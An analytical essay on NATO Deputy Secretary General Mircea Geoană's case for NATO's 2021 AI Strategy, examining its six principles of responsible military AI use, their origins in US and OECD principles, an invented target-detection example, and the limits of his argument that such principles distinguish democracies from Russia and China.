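# Mircea Geoană's Case for NATO's 2021 AI Strategy and Its Principles of Responsible Use

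## Geoană's role at NATO and the making of the strategy

Mircea Geoană, the Romanian diplomat who was Deputy Secretary General of NATO from 2019 to 2024, argued that democracies hold their military use of artificial intelligence (AI) to legal and ethical rules, and that this sets them apart from Russia and China. He also argued that armed forces outside NATO look to its standards, so its rules for military AI could be adopted worldwide. He meant the six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These principles are central to NATO's first Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the 2021 strategy), which NATO defence ministers agreed on 21 October 2021.

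NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of European and North American states. It had 30 members in 2021 and has 32 now. The members, called Allies, decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text. Geoană worked for the organisation, not for any member government. He made this case because Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, had asked him to promote new technology within NATO.

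### The deputy's office

The deputy secretary general is NATO's second-highest official. AFP's *NATO names first deputy chief from former eastern bloc* (2019) describes the post as "less prominent and influential" than the secretary general's. The deputy speaks for the alliance in public but cannot commit any government to anything. Geoană acknowledged this limit in *Remarks* (2021), delivered at the University of Chicago's business school on 21 June, when he told a French naval officer that it was "not for us to tell France or the US or the UK" how to organise their cyber defences. Each Ally likewise develops, buys and uses AI under its own law.

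Geoană's influence over technology came mostly from chairing the Innovation Board. When the Board met a group of outside experts in September 2020, NATO (2020) described the Board as a gathering of the organisation's senior leaders, who coordinate work on innovation, identify obstacles and push for practical fixes. NATO's current web page *Innovation and technology* lists the Board among the organisation's internal structures, separately from the committees on which Allied governments sit. One of those committees, the Digital Policy Committee, now leads on AI. So the chair could get NATO's own staff, commands and agencies (the NATO Enterprise) to work together, but he had no vote on what the Allies agreed.

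By Geoană's own account, Stoltenberg asked him to be NATO's "champion of innovation". He said so at least three times in 2021: in Chicago, in a talk to defence start-ups shortly before the June summit (NATO keeps the transcript), and at a Bulgarian conference on AI and cyber security in September (Geoană, 2021). There is little reason to doubt this, given his chairmanship. It also means that advocating for innovation was part of his job, which is useful to remember when reading his speeches.

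Geoană was born in 1958 and was 31 when Romania's communist government fell, so he had lived under it for about half his life by the time of the 2021 strategy. According to NATO's official biography, *Mircea Geoană*, he was Romania's ambassador to the United States from 1996 to 2000 and its foreign minister from 2000 to 2004, the year Romania joined NATO. As ambassador, he spent much of his time lobbying for that membership. In a talk that NATO (2023) transcribed, he remembered "running like crazy" to persuade American legislators and officials that his country deserved a place, and he said that freedom, prosperity and security are directly connected.

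Stoltenberg announced Geoană's appointment as NATO Deputy Secretary General in July 2019. Geoană was due to take up the post on 17 October (NATO, 2019). He was the first person from Central and Eastern Europe to hold it. He left in September 2024 to run for president of Romania.

Less than seven weeks after he started, Allied leaders met in London. Geoană spoke there on 3 December 2019 about the millions of Europeans "separated from our natural family by Communism", according to NATO's transcript. He also recalled the postcards the secret police sent every summer rejecting his application to travel to Western Europe. This history gives him a personal reason to believe that open societies will do better with new technology than closed ones, though it can't settle whether they will.

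### From the London meeting to the ministers' decision

At the London meeting the leaders also agreed on a roadmap for what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies, with seven priority areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. In their joint declaration they promised to keep the alliance's technological edge "while preserving our values and norms", but they did not specify which values and norms they meant.

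Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, pointed out that gap in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He reported that the talks had not yet produced a common position and that "there is no agreed NATO policy in this area." Individual Allies had moved ahead on their own. France had a defence AI strategy with principles on international law, human control and the responsibility of commanders, and the US Department of Defense had just adopted five principles. Hill noticed that such documents drew on the same vocabulary, but he was unsure whether two governments that both wrote "responsible" or "traceable" would apply the word in the same way to a specific military system.

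He offered some reasons for the slow start. Diplomats in Geneva were already discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention, and Allies hesitated to repeat the exercise in Brussels. Governments were also reluctant to take positions that might constrain innovation or put those who follow the rules at a disadvantage against those who don't. Hill thought silence would do more harm. If Allies suspected that each other's AI rested on unsettled law, they would trust it less and their forces would work together less well. Some Allies, he said, might see a system that speeds up decisions in a crisis as a way around the North Atlantic Council, where all Allies decide by consensus, and might then turn against military AI altogether.

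Hill wanted common rules for the sake of trust among Allies. He presents China as a technological competitor in his essay, but his case for rules does not depend on a contrast with authoritarian states. Geoană later put that contrast near the front of his own case.

In July 2020, Stoltenberg set up an advisory group of 12 experts from industry and universities. At their first meeting with the Innovation Board that September, which Geoană chaired, they made technical recommendations and also stressed the importance of "strong ethical principles".

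Two months later Edward Hunter Christie, deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit, described the staff's work on AI policy in NATO's magazine, *NATO Review*. He argued that adopting AI quickly and governing it responsibly are complementary, because some principles are also engineering requirements. For example, a government that commits to governability needs systems that can detect unintended consequences and that people can shut down when they misbehave. Engineers must design and test for those abilities, and what they learn helps make the principle more exact.

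Christie also borrowed a way of sorting military AI from RAND, an American think tank. Enterprise AI includes personnel and finance systems, where a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone. Operational AI includes the control software of an unmanned vehicle, where a failure could kill. Mission support (logistics, maintenance, some intelligence work) lies in between. He did not propose wording for any NATO principles, but suggested that the principles some Allies had already published, together with 11 guiding principles from the UN talks, could serve as a baseline for consultations.

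Both ideas appear in the 2021 strategy. NATO's published summary has the same division into enterprise, mission support and operational levels, and its governability principle uses nearly the same phrases about unintended consequences and deactivation. The match suggests that the substance came from national defence ministries, and then through the staff, before Geoană's 2021 speeches. It doesn't show that Christie drafted the clause, because he had found those phrases in national principles.

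In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed an overarching technology strategy, "Foster and Protect". "Foster" refers to helping Allies develop and adopt technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "Protect" refers to keeping hostile states from exploiting or interfering with them. Plans for individual technologies were to follow, beginning with data and AI.

David van Weel, Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, was in charge of that work. *David van Weel*, a profile by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes him as head of the division responsible for AI and data policy, cyber threats, terrorism and energy security. In *Artificial intelligence leads NATO’s new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech* (2021), an article on the defence technology news site C4ISRNET, van Weel said he expected an AI strategy by the summer, with principles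 for responsible use, plans for technical standards and guidance on export controls. He talked mostly about interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. He said the problem was how to keep all 30 members "on the same hymn sheet" as they took up unfamiliar technology at different speeds.

Van Weel gave that interview on 4 March 2021. On the same day, Geoană (2021) told a European Parliament committee in *Opening remarks* that responsible use of AI needed "a common framework" based on the rule of law and democratic values. He was making the public case for a strategy his colleagues were already preparing. Van Weel's staff were working on it, and van Weel could tell the reporter what it would contain.

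At their summit in Brussels on 14 June 2021, NATO leaders dealt more with money and institutions than with principles. They agreed to launch the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which runs competitions for companies with technologies that have military uses and has a network of test centres. They also agreed to create the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund that each Ally can choose to join.

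In Chicago, a week after the summit, Geoană spoke as if NATO had already agreed its AI strategy. Answering a question about NATO's role in innovation without a script, he referred to "our recent AI strategy" and said that NATO had decided "the way in which AI is used or not used in combat". But shortly before the summit he had told the start-ups that NATO was still working on a strategy, and in July NATO announced that it was "currently finalizing" the text. The summary published in October does not list permitted or forbidden uses in combat. By September he had the timing right, telling the Bulgarian conference that Allies would agree the strategy the following month. His mistake in Chicago is a reason to rely on the Allies' own texts for what they decided, and to use his speeches as evidence of his own views.

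### What the ministers agreed

The defence ministers met in Brussels on 21 and 22 October 2021. On the first day, they agreed the AI strategy and approved the alliance's first policy on the use of data (NATO, 2021). VentureBeat reported that week that Stoltenberg had presented the effort as a response to "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies". Geoană described it in similar terms. The same report noted that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had developed technology for autonomous weapons, while Belgium and Germany had voiced concern about it. Any text on military AI had to be acceptable to all of these governments.

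The ministers gave the strategy four aims, which in shortened form are:

- to provide a basis for NATO and Allies to lead by example and to encourage the responsible development and use of AI in defence;
- to speed up the adoption of AI and improve interoperability within the alliance;
- to protect and monitor the Allies' own AI technologies and their ability to innovate, which includes putting the six principles into practice;
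- to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors.

Responsible use comes first on the strategy's list, but the list is also a plan for getting more AI into Allied forces faster. The final text keeps Christie's pairing of adoption and responsibility. The public version names no adversary. Geoană repeatedly brought up Russia and China in his speeches, but the closest the public version comes to mentioning them is the phrase "state actors", which could be read as referring to them.

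After the ministers agreed to the strategy, van Weel did much of the explaining. In C4ISRNET's *NATO ups the ante on disruptive tech, artificial intelligence* (2021), he set out the next steps, including AI test centres under DIANA and a review board to turn the principles into practice. On 7 December he introduced the strategy to an American audience in a webinar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. He was not its sole author either, since his division prepared the text, other staff such as Christie worked on the policy, and 30 governments had to accept the result. Geoană contributed by chairing the Board that coordinated NATO's internal work on technology and by arguing for the strategy in public.

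NATO has never published the full strategy. It released a summary on 22 October 2021, and even that was unusual for the organisation. "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot," van Weel told the webinar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The summary contains the six principles of responsible use and the four aims. When the Allies revised the strategy in 2024, NATO said the original had "four Aims and six Outcomes", but the 2021 summary does not include the outcomes. Outsiders therefore cannot read the full set of results the Allies had agreed to work towards.

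## What the six principles require

The summary that NATO released gives all six principles in full, in fewer than 200 words. In a single introductory sentence, the Allies and NATO promise that the principles will govern any AI they develop or "consider for deployment", at every stage of its life cycle.

### Scope and legal weight

The 2021 strategy is a political promise, not a treaty, and its summary provides for no court, inspector or penalty if an Ally breaks it. The summary also says the principles "do not affect or supersede existing obligations and commitments", national or international. A government therefore can't use them to excuse itself from a treaty it has joined, and nobody can use them to place a new legal duty on a government. If an Ally ignored them, the others would presumably complain and might be reluctant to connect their systems to its own.

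NATO calls the principles a "baseline", and Allies with stricter rules could keep them. It notes that some Allies already had their own principles, though few did. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), published two months before the ministers met, reported that the United States was the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence AI. France had published detailed views, but Stanley-Lockman did not count them as necessarily official policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* (Gray and Ertan, 2021) found that most Allies other than the United States and France had no dedicated defence AI strategy at all. The six principles were therefore probably the first position that most Allied governments had taken on the subject.

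The principles apply very widely, to "all types of AI applications", and the summary contains no definition of AI that would narrow this. Gray and Ertan report that NATO's science organisation uses a broad definition, which includes both decades-old systems built from hand-written rules and newer ones that learn from data. The phrase "consider for deployment" extends the principles to software that a ministry buys from a company. NATO also applies them to autonomous systems, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026). The fund assesses companies against the principles, and its copy of them, dated June 2026, matches the 2021 wording almost exactly. NATO made carrying out the principles a priority when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024.

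One short list therefore has to cover both payroll software and the controls of an armed drone. That is the best defence of the word "appropriate", which appears in some form in three of the six principles, because a payroll clerk and an artillery commander need different amounts of care and explanation. But each government decides for itself what is appropriate, so Hill's worry from 2020 that two governments might write the same word and apply it differently still holds.

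### The principles one by one

Lawfulness commits Allies to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable". This obligation is firm but not new, since states must obey the law whether or not they use AI. The word "developed" is useful because it extends the principle to the design stage, when engineers can still change the system easily. "As applicable" allows for differences in Allies' legal duties. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the European Allies but not the United States or Canada, and the United States has never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out how attackers must verify their targets. Two Allies could therefore run identical software in the same operation under different rules, and both would satisfy this principle.

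The principle of responsibility and accountability promises "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Its firmer requirement is that "clear human responsibility shall apply", so neither a developer nor a commander can simply blame the software. The word "shall" is weak evidence of a legal duty, although lawyers often read it that way and it appears nowhere else in the list, because NATO's later principles for biotechnology and human enhancement use "will" in the same clause. More importantly, the principle requires somebody to answer for the outcome but doesn't require a person to make or approve each decision. It also doesn't specify whether the operator, the commander or the official who approved the system is responsible.

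The principle of explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Explainability means that people can understand why a system produced a given output, and traceability means that they can reconstruct how engineers built it and from what data. In practice, developers have to keep records that a reviewer can follow, because the principle includes verification, assessment and validation at NATO or national level. The wording doesn't specify who must be able to understand the system, though an explanation that satisfies an engineer with a week to read the training records may be useless to a soldier with ten seconds.

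Reliability is the most concrete of the six principles, and its wording does not include "appropriate". A developer must define "explicit, well-defined use cases" and then test the system's safety, security and robustness within them for as long as it is in service. If a commander uses the tool for a different job, those tests do not cover it. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO connects this principle with sabotage, saying that Allies "must strive" to protect their AI from manipulation and "should develop" security requirements that include stress tests. NATO sets no pass mark for any of these tests. Testing is to include "established" certification procedures, but NATO did not set up a Review Board and ask it to write a certification standard for responsible AI until October 2022.

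Governability applies to a system's users as well as its designers, because users must keep to its intended functions. The system must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for intervention when it misbehaves. The word "detect" implies that someone monitors the system in service. Disengagement and deactivation follow the words "such as", so they are examples of intervention. There may be a good reason for that, since switching off an air-defence system during an attack could be worse than handing it over to manual control. The principle does not require a person to approve each strike, and none of the six principles prohibits autonomous weapons.

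Bias mitigation has the weakest obligation, because Allies promise only to try. They will take "proactive steps" to "minimise any unintended bias" in the development and use of AI and in data sets. The word "unintended" is necessary in a military list because engineers design targeting systems to treat a tank differently from a bus. But it also excludes deliberate bias, which only the lawfulness principle would cover. A later paragraph of the summary mentions biases against individual traits, such as gender and ethnicity, which are more relevant to recruitment software than to most weapons.

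### What NATO took over and what it added

The closest model for NATO's six principles is the set of five that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, had spent 15 months on its recommendations, according to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). Stanley-Lockman reports that officials from "close partner nations" took part in the Board's consultations, so the American text may already have reflected some Allied thinking when NATO borrowed from it.

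In May 2019, before NATO adopted its strategy, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a civilian list of principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding either. An early list of its adherents includes 25 of the 30 states that were in NATO in 2021, among them Geoană's Romania.

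| NATO (2021) | US Defense Department (2020) | OECD (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle | Respect for the rule of law and human rights, under "human-centred values and fairness" |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | Accountability |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | Transparency and explainability |
| Reliability | Reliable | Robustness, security and safety |
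| Governability | Governable | No direct match; "capacity for human determination" comes closest |
| Bias mitigation | Equitable | Fairness |
| None | None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in December 2021 that NATO's principles resemble the American list. In places the wording is nearly the same. The principles that the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed that May already included the phrases "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "explicit, well-defined uses". They also called for testing across the life cycle and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

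NATO's principles differ from the American ones in small ways, some of which matter. The American principles specify who must act, as in "DoD personnel will exercise" judgment and "the Department will take" steps against bias. NATO's do not, probably because the actor is usually a national ministry and the 30 governments were unwilling to assign each other tasks. The American traceability principle requires that "relevant personnel" understand the technology and that methods be "auditable", and NATO's version omits both phrases. NATO's reliability principle requires testing for "robustness" where the American one requires testing for "effectiveness", and it adds certification. NATO's governability principle adds human-machine interaction and covers use as well as design.

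The bias principle was weakened somewhat before NATO adopted it. ANSI (2019), the American standards institute, reported that the Board had recommended steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons". The department changed "avoid" to "minimize" and dropped the reference to harm. NATO kept the weaker verb but extended the principle to data sets, where much bias starts.

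NATO's main addition to the Pentagon's five principles is lawfulness. The Pentagon described its principles as building on existing legal and policy frameworks and did not list lawfulness separately. An alliance has no single legal framework to cite. Stanley-Lockman found that all the allied approaches she examined shared two themes, compliance with existing law and keeping humans central, so 30 governments could readily agree on lawfulness. Listing it creates no new law, but a project team that works through the list now has to address the legal question alongside the engineering ones.

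Unlike NATO's principles, the American ones were linked to binding internal rules. When the Department of Defense updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, it required any AI in such weapons to be consistent with the five principles. That link is now in doubt. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use and orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Legality is therefore now the main test in those contracts, although the American list had no lawfulness principle. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) interprets the order on contracts as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In June President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days,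 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum does not mention the five principles, though it requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and keeps commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy.

Washington does not seem to have dropped the rest. The Pentagon still had guidelines for responsible AI in October 2026, when a congressional watchdog reported that projects do not always follow them closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

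NATO's borrowing from the OECD is harder to establish, because the summary credits "Allied approaches" and work in international forums without naming any. Two of NATO's titles do seem to combine OECD and American terms, joining the OECD's "explainability" and "accountability" to the Americans' "traceable" and "responsible". But the OECD wrote for the people AI affects, who should be able to understand a system's outcome and challenge it if it harms them. NATO's principles include nothing like this, and it is hard to see how a driver whose lorry appears on a target list could challenge its inclusion. Governability came from defence. The OECD added a provision for overriding or decommissioning misbehaving systems only in May 2024.

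### An invented example: searching for missile launchers

Suppose an Ally buys a tool that searches drone footage for mobile missile launchers. The tool and its figures are invented, but the task is realistic. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) cited systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as an example of what the American principles cover. Gray and Ertan describe a drone that might recognise a mobile missile base after training on labelled photographs.

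The footage shows 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The tool finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The share is low because launchers are rare, not because the tool is especially bad. A small error rate on the 9,900 other vehicles produces far more flags than a high success rate on the 100 launchers.

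The reliability principle helps most here. If the developer tests the tool on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, the same error rates produce 475 flags, 450 of them correct, and the developer can report that 95% of flags are right. Testing "within those use cases" should rule out such a test, because launchers do not make up half the traffic in the field. If the tool only picks out images for an analyst to check, it is useful, since it cuts 10,000 vehicles to 585 and keeps 90 of the 100 launchers. But if a unit fires at whatever the tool flags, 495 of those 585 targets are not launchers. The principle requires the Ally to decide which of these jobs the tool is for and to test it for that job. It sets no error threshold for either, so it does not require the false-alarm rate to fall from 5% to about 0.9%, the level at which half the flags would be right.

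Lawfulness rules out the second use in practice, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and a flag that is wrong 85% of the time provides very little verification. The law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate either. If an officer orders a strike on a flagged vehicle that turns out to be a grain lorry, the responsibility principle requires that a person be held accountable. National rules determine how far the blame extends to the developer who set the tool's sensitivity or to the official who accepted it.

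The analyst mostly needs to know that about one flag in seven is correct. "Appropriately understandable" might mean giving the analyst that figure, or only outlining the suspicious shape, and whoever applies the principle decides which.

Governability means that somebody must be able to notice when the tool starts to fail, for instance because the enemy has put out decoys, and to intervene, most obviously by switching it off. How bad the results must get before someone intervenes is an open question, as is who controls the switch. The White House has partly answered the second question for American forces by requiring that no company be able to disable a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

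Suppose 300 of the 495 false flags are grain lorries, because the training photographs contained hardly any. This is unintended bias in a data set, and the developer has to take steps to reduce it, such as adding photographs of lorries. If the system still flags 200 lorries as launchers afterwards, the developer has arguably met the obligation, which was only to take steps.

The summary does not name anyone to check whether the principles are followed. NATO promises "risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI itself, but that promise does not cover the Allies, whose forces fly most of the drones. One Ally might accept the tool if 15% of its flags are correct, while its neighbour insists on 50%. Both could report in good faith that they had followed all six principles, yet their officers in the same headquarters would disagree about how much to trust a flag.

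## Geoană's argument that the principles set democracies apart

The principles are loosely worded, but in speeches between 2020 and 2023 Geoană presented responsible use as the difference between NATO's military AI and that of Russia and China. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but he repeated its parts often enough that their order is fairly clear.

| Claim | Date and occasion |
|---|---|
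| Authoritarian rivals are racing ahead on AI with little regard for rights | 28 September 2020, HumanAIze, an online forum on AI; 13 July 2021, a summit of the US National Security Commission on AI |
| Open societies innovate better than closed ones | 28 September 2020, HumanAIze; 13 July 2021, the US commission's summit |
| Military AI needs public trust, so NATO must communicate its principles openly | 4 March 2021, a European Parliament committee; 13 July 2021, the US commission's summit |
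| The EU regulates and NATO sets standards, which others then adopt | 19 May 2021, Defence Disrupted, a conference for start-ups; 13 July 2021, the US commission's summit |
| The principles therefore set NATO apart from its competitors | 25 October 2022, NATO Edge, a technology conference; 3 November 2022, the Prague Cyber Security Conference |

The word "therefore" in the last row is a reconstruction. In NATO's transcript of the Prague speech, Geoană goes straight from values and human rights to the contrast with competitors.

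### What he stressed before and after adoption

Before NATO had AI principles, Geoană (2020), in *Speech*, pointed to a commitment to international law and a willingness to discuss "hard ethical questions". He said competitors "may not want to face up to the important ethical dimensions" of new technology. In *Conversation* (2021), at Defence Disrupted, he called ethical norms and democratic values "our number one strategic difference with our opponents". Ministers agreed the principles five months later, which gave him a document to support the contrast.

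In November 2021, with the strategy in place, Geoană said that NATO was setting norms of responsible use "unlike other actors", who had little or no regard for human rights and international law, according to NATO's transcript of his remarks. He made the point most forcefully a year later, just after defence ministers had set up the Review Board. Geoană (2022), in *Keynote speech*, told the NATO Edge audience that adopting principles based on values and human rights "is what sets us apart from our competitors". He repeated the line in Prague nine days later, and NATO (2022) quoted it in a press release. He gave two more speeches on responsible technology in the next five days.

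In 2023 Geoană talked more about institutions and talent. At the Munich Security Conference in February, he discussed how the Review Board could advance responsible innovation and stressed the need to involve younger people, according to a NATO release carried by Publicnow (2023). At a conference on responsible innovation in Brussels that November, he repeated his claim that democracies unleash creativity and authoritarian systems restrict it. He said the alliance was innovating cooperatively, differently and "most of all, responsibly" (NATO, 2023).

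Since Geoană left office, his reported remarks have been about military capacity. *Europe Must Step Up* (Biggs, 2025) summarises a conversation in which he discussed European defence, the American alliance and private innovation, but does not mention the principles. In May 2026, after Russian drones caused a serious incident in Romania, he called for better technology and faster procurement (Agerpres, *Lack of military capabilities and procurement mechanism creates vulnerability after Galati incident*, 2026). Two appearances are too few to show that he has dropped the subject, which he may well have raised elsewhere.

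### Do rivals disregard rights?

Geoană told the European Parliament committee in March 2021 that Russia and China were developing AI "with little regard for human rights and data privacy", and he used almost the same words at the US commission's summit in July. He and others gave mostly civilian examples. In Parliament he mentioned cyber attacks on hospitals during the pandemic, and at Defence Disrupted he described regimes that use technology to control their own populations. Mînzat's *The Republic of Moldova must use AI tools to counter propaganda* reports a video message in which Geoană accused Russia and China of aggressive disinformation. Stavros Lambrinidis, then the EU's ambassador to the United States, said on the July panel with Geoană that China was using face and voice recognition to repress people.

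These are serious charges, but they concern policing, sabotage and propaganda. The six principles deal with other matters, such as how an army tests a targeting system and who is responsible for its mistakes. A government that spies on its citizens can still test its missiles carefully, if only to make sure they hit their intended targets.

Geoană could reply that a state that lets nobody challenge its surveillance is unlikely to let anyone challenge its army. That seems a reasonable guess and is probably correct about accountability. It is weaker on reliability, because a dictator's generals have their own practical reasons to want software that works.

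### Do open societies innovate better?

Geoană told the HumanAIze forum that free and democratic societies are "far more conducive for innovation and progress than their opposites", and said he knew this from living under communism as a Romanian. He brought up communist Romania again at the US commission's summit, when he rejected the idea that closed societies could perform better in the end.

But Geoană also warned at HumanAIze that the West might be on the verge of a "Sputnik moment" in which other powers overtook it. The comparison is awkward for him because the Soviet Union, a closed society, launched the first satellite. A month later he told an Atlantic Council event that China had "all the ingredients of global supremacy on technology", as Golden (2020) reported in *The transatlantic alliance needs to work together to gain technological edge*.

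Geoană's warnings and his confidence are consistent if he meant the long run. The Soviet lead in space, for example, did not last. But he also told the summit that adversaries could not overtake the Allies "if – and only if – we step up our game". That condition makes his claim very hard to test, because if China pulled ahead, he could say that the Allies had failed to step up.

Communist Romania is also a poor guide to modern China. It had a planned economy with little room for private firms, while China has large technology companies and, as Geoană pointed out at the Atlantic Council, a growing export market. What he saw before 1989 is good evidence of what repression does to people, but weaker evidence of how fast a rich one-party state can build AI.

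The argument also has a gap, because universities, venture capital and free speech might give democracies an edge whether or not their defence ministries adopt principles for AI. Geoană needs his claim about trust to connect openness with the principles.

### Trust, speed and restraint

Geoană told the European Parliament committee that effective use of AI "will also require full trust between Allies" and the trust of the public. At the US commission's summit, he said NATO would communicate openly about its principles because military uses of AI are sensitive for part of the public. In May, he had told the start-ups that many citizens, mainly young ones, worried about autonomous weapons and uses of data that depart from "our moral compass".

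Trust matters for defence technology as well as elections, because engineers who distrust the armed forces can work on something else. Geoană estimated at the July summit that companies and universities produce 90% of the technology that defence now uses, excluding hypersonic weapons. He made the link between trust and cooperation explicit in a speech that NATO transcribed, saying that NATO wanted an environment "where innovators feel safe and comfortable cooperating with the defence and security sector". GoTech World's report of his appearance at that technology conference on 4 November 2022 contains much of the same wording.

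This is the most plausible part of his case, because it gives a democracy a practical reason to limit itself. But it is a prediction about how people will react, and at the parliamentary hearing and the July summit he cited no survey showing that published principles raise trust. People might reasonably wait to see how a military behaves before they trust it.

Geoană also argued that responsible use speeds up adoption. According to NATO's *working together on new technologies for a more peaceful future* (2022), a release on his speech to a conference of data and AI officials, the alliance works to "hasten the adoption" of new technologies by making principles of responsible use central to its approach.

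One objection is that following the principles takes time. The reliability principle requires testing a system for each defined use throughout its life. Suppose a supplier updates its drone software every month and a proper test takes six weeks. An Ally using the software then has to skip some updates or put some into service before testing is complete. An enemy that does not test its software can field every update immediately. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 restates the six principles but also calls it vital to use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

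Geoană's answer works when distrust is holding a system back. If pilots refuse to rely on a tool, or its designers refuse to sell it, then testing and clear rules may get it into service sooner. When the tool already works well enough and everybody wants it, further testing only delays it. An Ally may decide that the delay is worth it, because the untested tool could kill the wrong people. But then it has accepted a delay for the sake of its values, which is a more demanding position than the one Geoană usually presented. In his parliamentary remarks, on the July panel and at NATO Edge, he gave no example of a system that the principles had sped up.

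### The gold standard

Geoană told the start-ups that NATO lacks the EU's power to regulate but has "the power of standardisation". He said that once NATO adopts a standard, it becomes the gold standard "almost instantly", and even adversaries take note. He made the same point about defence standards at the July summit and gave it as a reason for making AI one of the first technologies to get its own strategy.

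Geoană was later less sure that NATO would automatically set the standard for ethical military AI. In September 2021 he told a Bulgarian conference that NATO was "committed" to setting it, whereas NATO (2021) announced that the coming strategy "will set the standard". At the Prague 5G Conference he said that NATO was "determined to become the standard setter", according to NATO. By autumn 2022, a year after the strategy was adopted, he was calling the gold standard "our ambition", which implies that adoption had not automatically set it.

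The comparison with NATO's technical standards is weak. Those standards spread because ignoring them is inconvenient. When Allies agree on a calibre for artillery shells, a country that chooses another can't share its neighbours' ammunition. Ethical principles don't spread this way, because a drone can still fly alongside other Allies' drones even if its maker kept no record of its training data.

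NATO could create some pressure by certifying AI systems, but only if it had a test that a product could pass or fail. If 30 defence ministries bought only certified AI, suppliers would design their products to meet the standard and sell the same products elsewhere. Geoană also counted more than 40 partner countries, including Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and these countries have reasons to keep their forces compatible with NATO's.

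Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary general, made a similar point on the July panel. Asked how the OECD would put its AI principles into practice, he said that "standards mean very little if they're not operationalised or implemented". He described an online observatory that lets governments compare national policies, and a catalogue of tools that help developers find and reduce bias. He was not criticising NATO, which had yet to adopt its principles. But his point applies to any such list, so whether NATO's principles are a gold standard depends on what NATO did after October 2021.

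Lambrinidis told the panel about the EU's proposed law on AI, but the AI Act that grew out of it exempts military systems. Geoană's division of labour, in which the EU regulates and NATO sets standards, therefore leaves military AI mainly to voluntary principles and national law.

His two largest claims are also in tension. If NATO's principles become the world standard and rivals adopt them too, having them no longer sets democracies apart. Geoană could reply that democracies will adopt them sincerely and others won't, but then the difference is in how countries act, which adopting the principles doesn't prove.

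### Who signs similar words

Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) give some evidence on both claims. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first, in The Hague in February 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* credits it with taking "responsible AI", a term the United States and NATO often used, to a much wider group of states. That supports Geoană's view that others follow NATO's lead, although Western governments and organisations largely drove the event.

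The list of signatories does not support Geoană's argument. China was among the 57 states that endorsed the summit's short Call to Action, while India, Brazil and South Africa, all democracies, attended but did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia, so its absence from the list does not show whether it would have signed. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty against autonomous weapons, which they preferred to a voluntary standard.

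China committed itself to little by signing the Call, which Just Security described as unspecific about concrete measures and cautious in its commitments. China did not endorse the next document, the Blueprint for Action, which more than 60 states endorsed in Seoul in 2024. If the series had ended there, Geoană could have said that China signs general statements but does not take part once practical work begins.

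The third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, spoils that reading. Its purpose was to turn the earlier principles into practice. States agreed on a document that REAIM (2026) titled *Pathways to Action*, and neither China nor the United States endorsed it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, called it the first outcome document in the series without either of them. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, lists some of its 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. An official trained on NATO's list would recognise most of them. (The report also says that China endorsed neither earlier document, but Just Security's account, written a month after the Hague summit, includes it among the 2023 signatories.)

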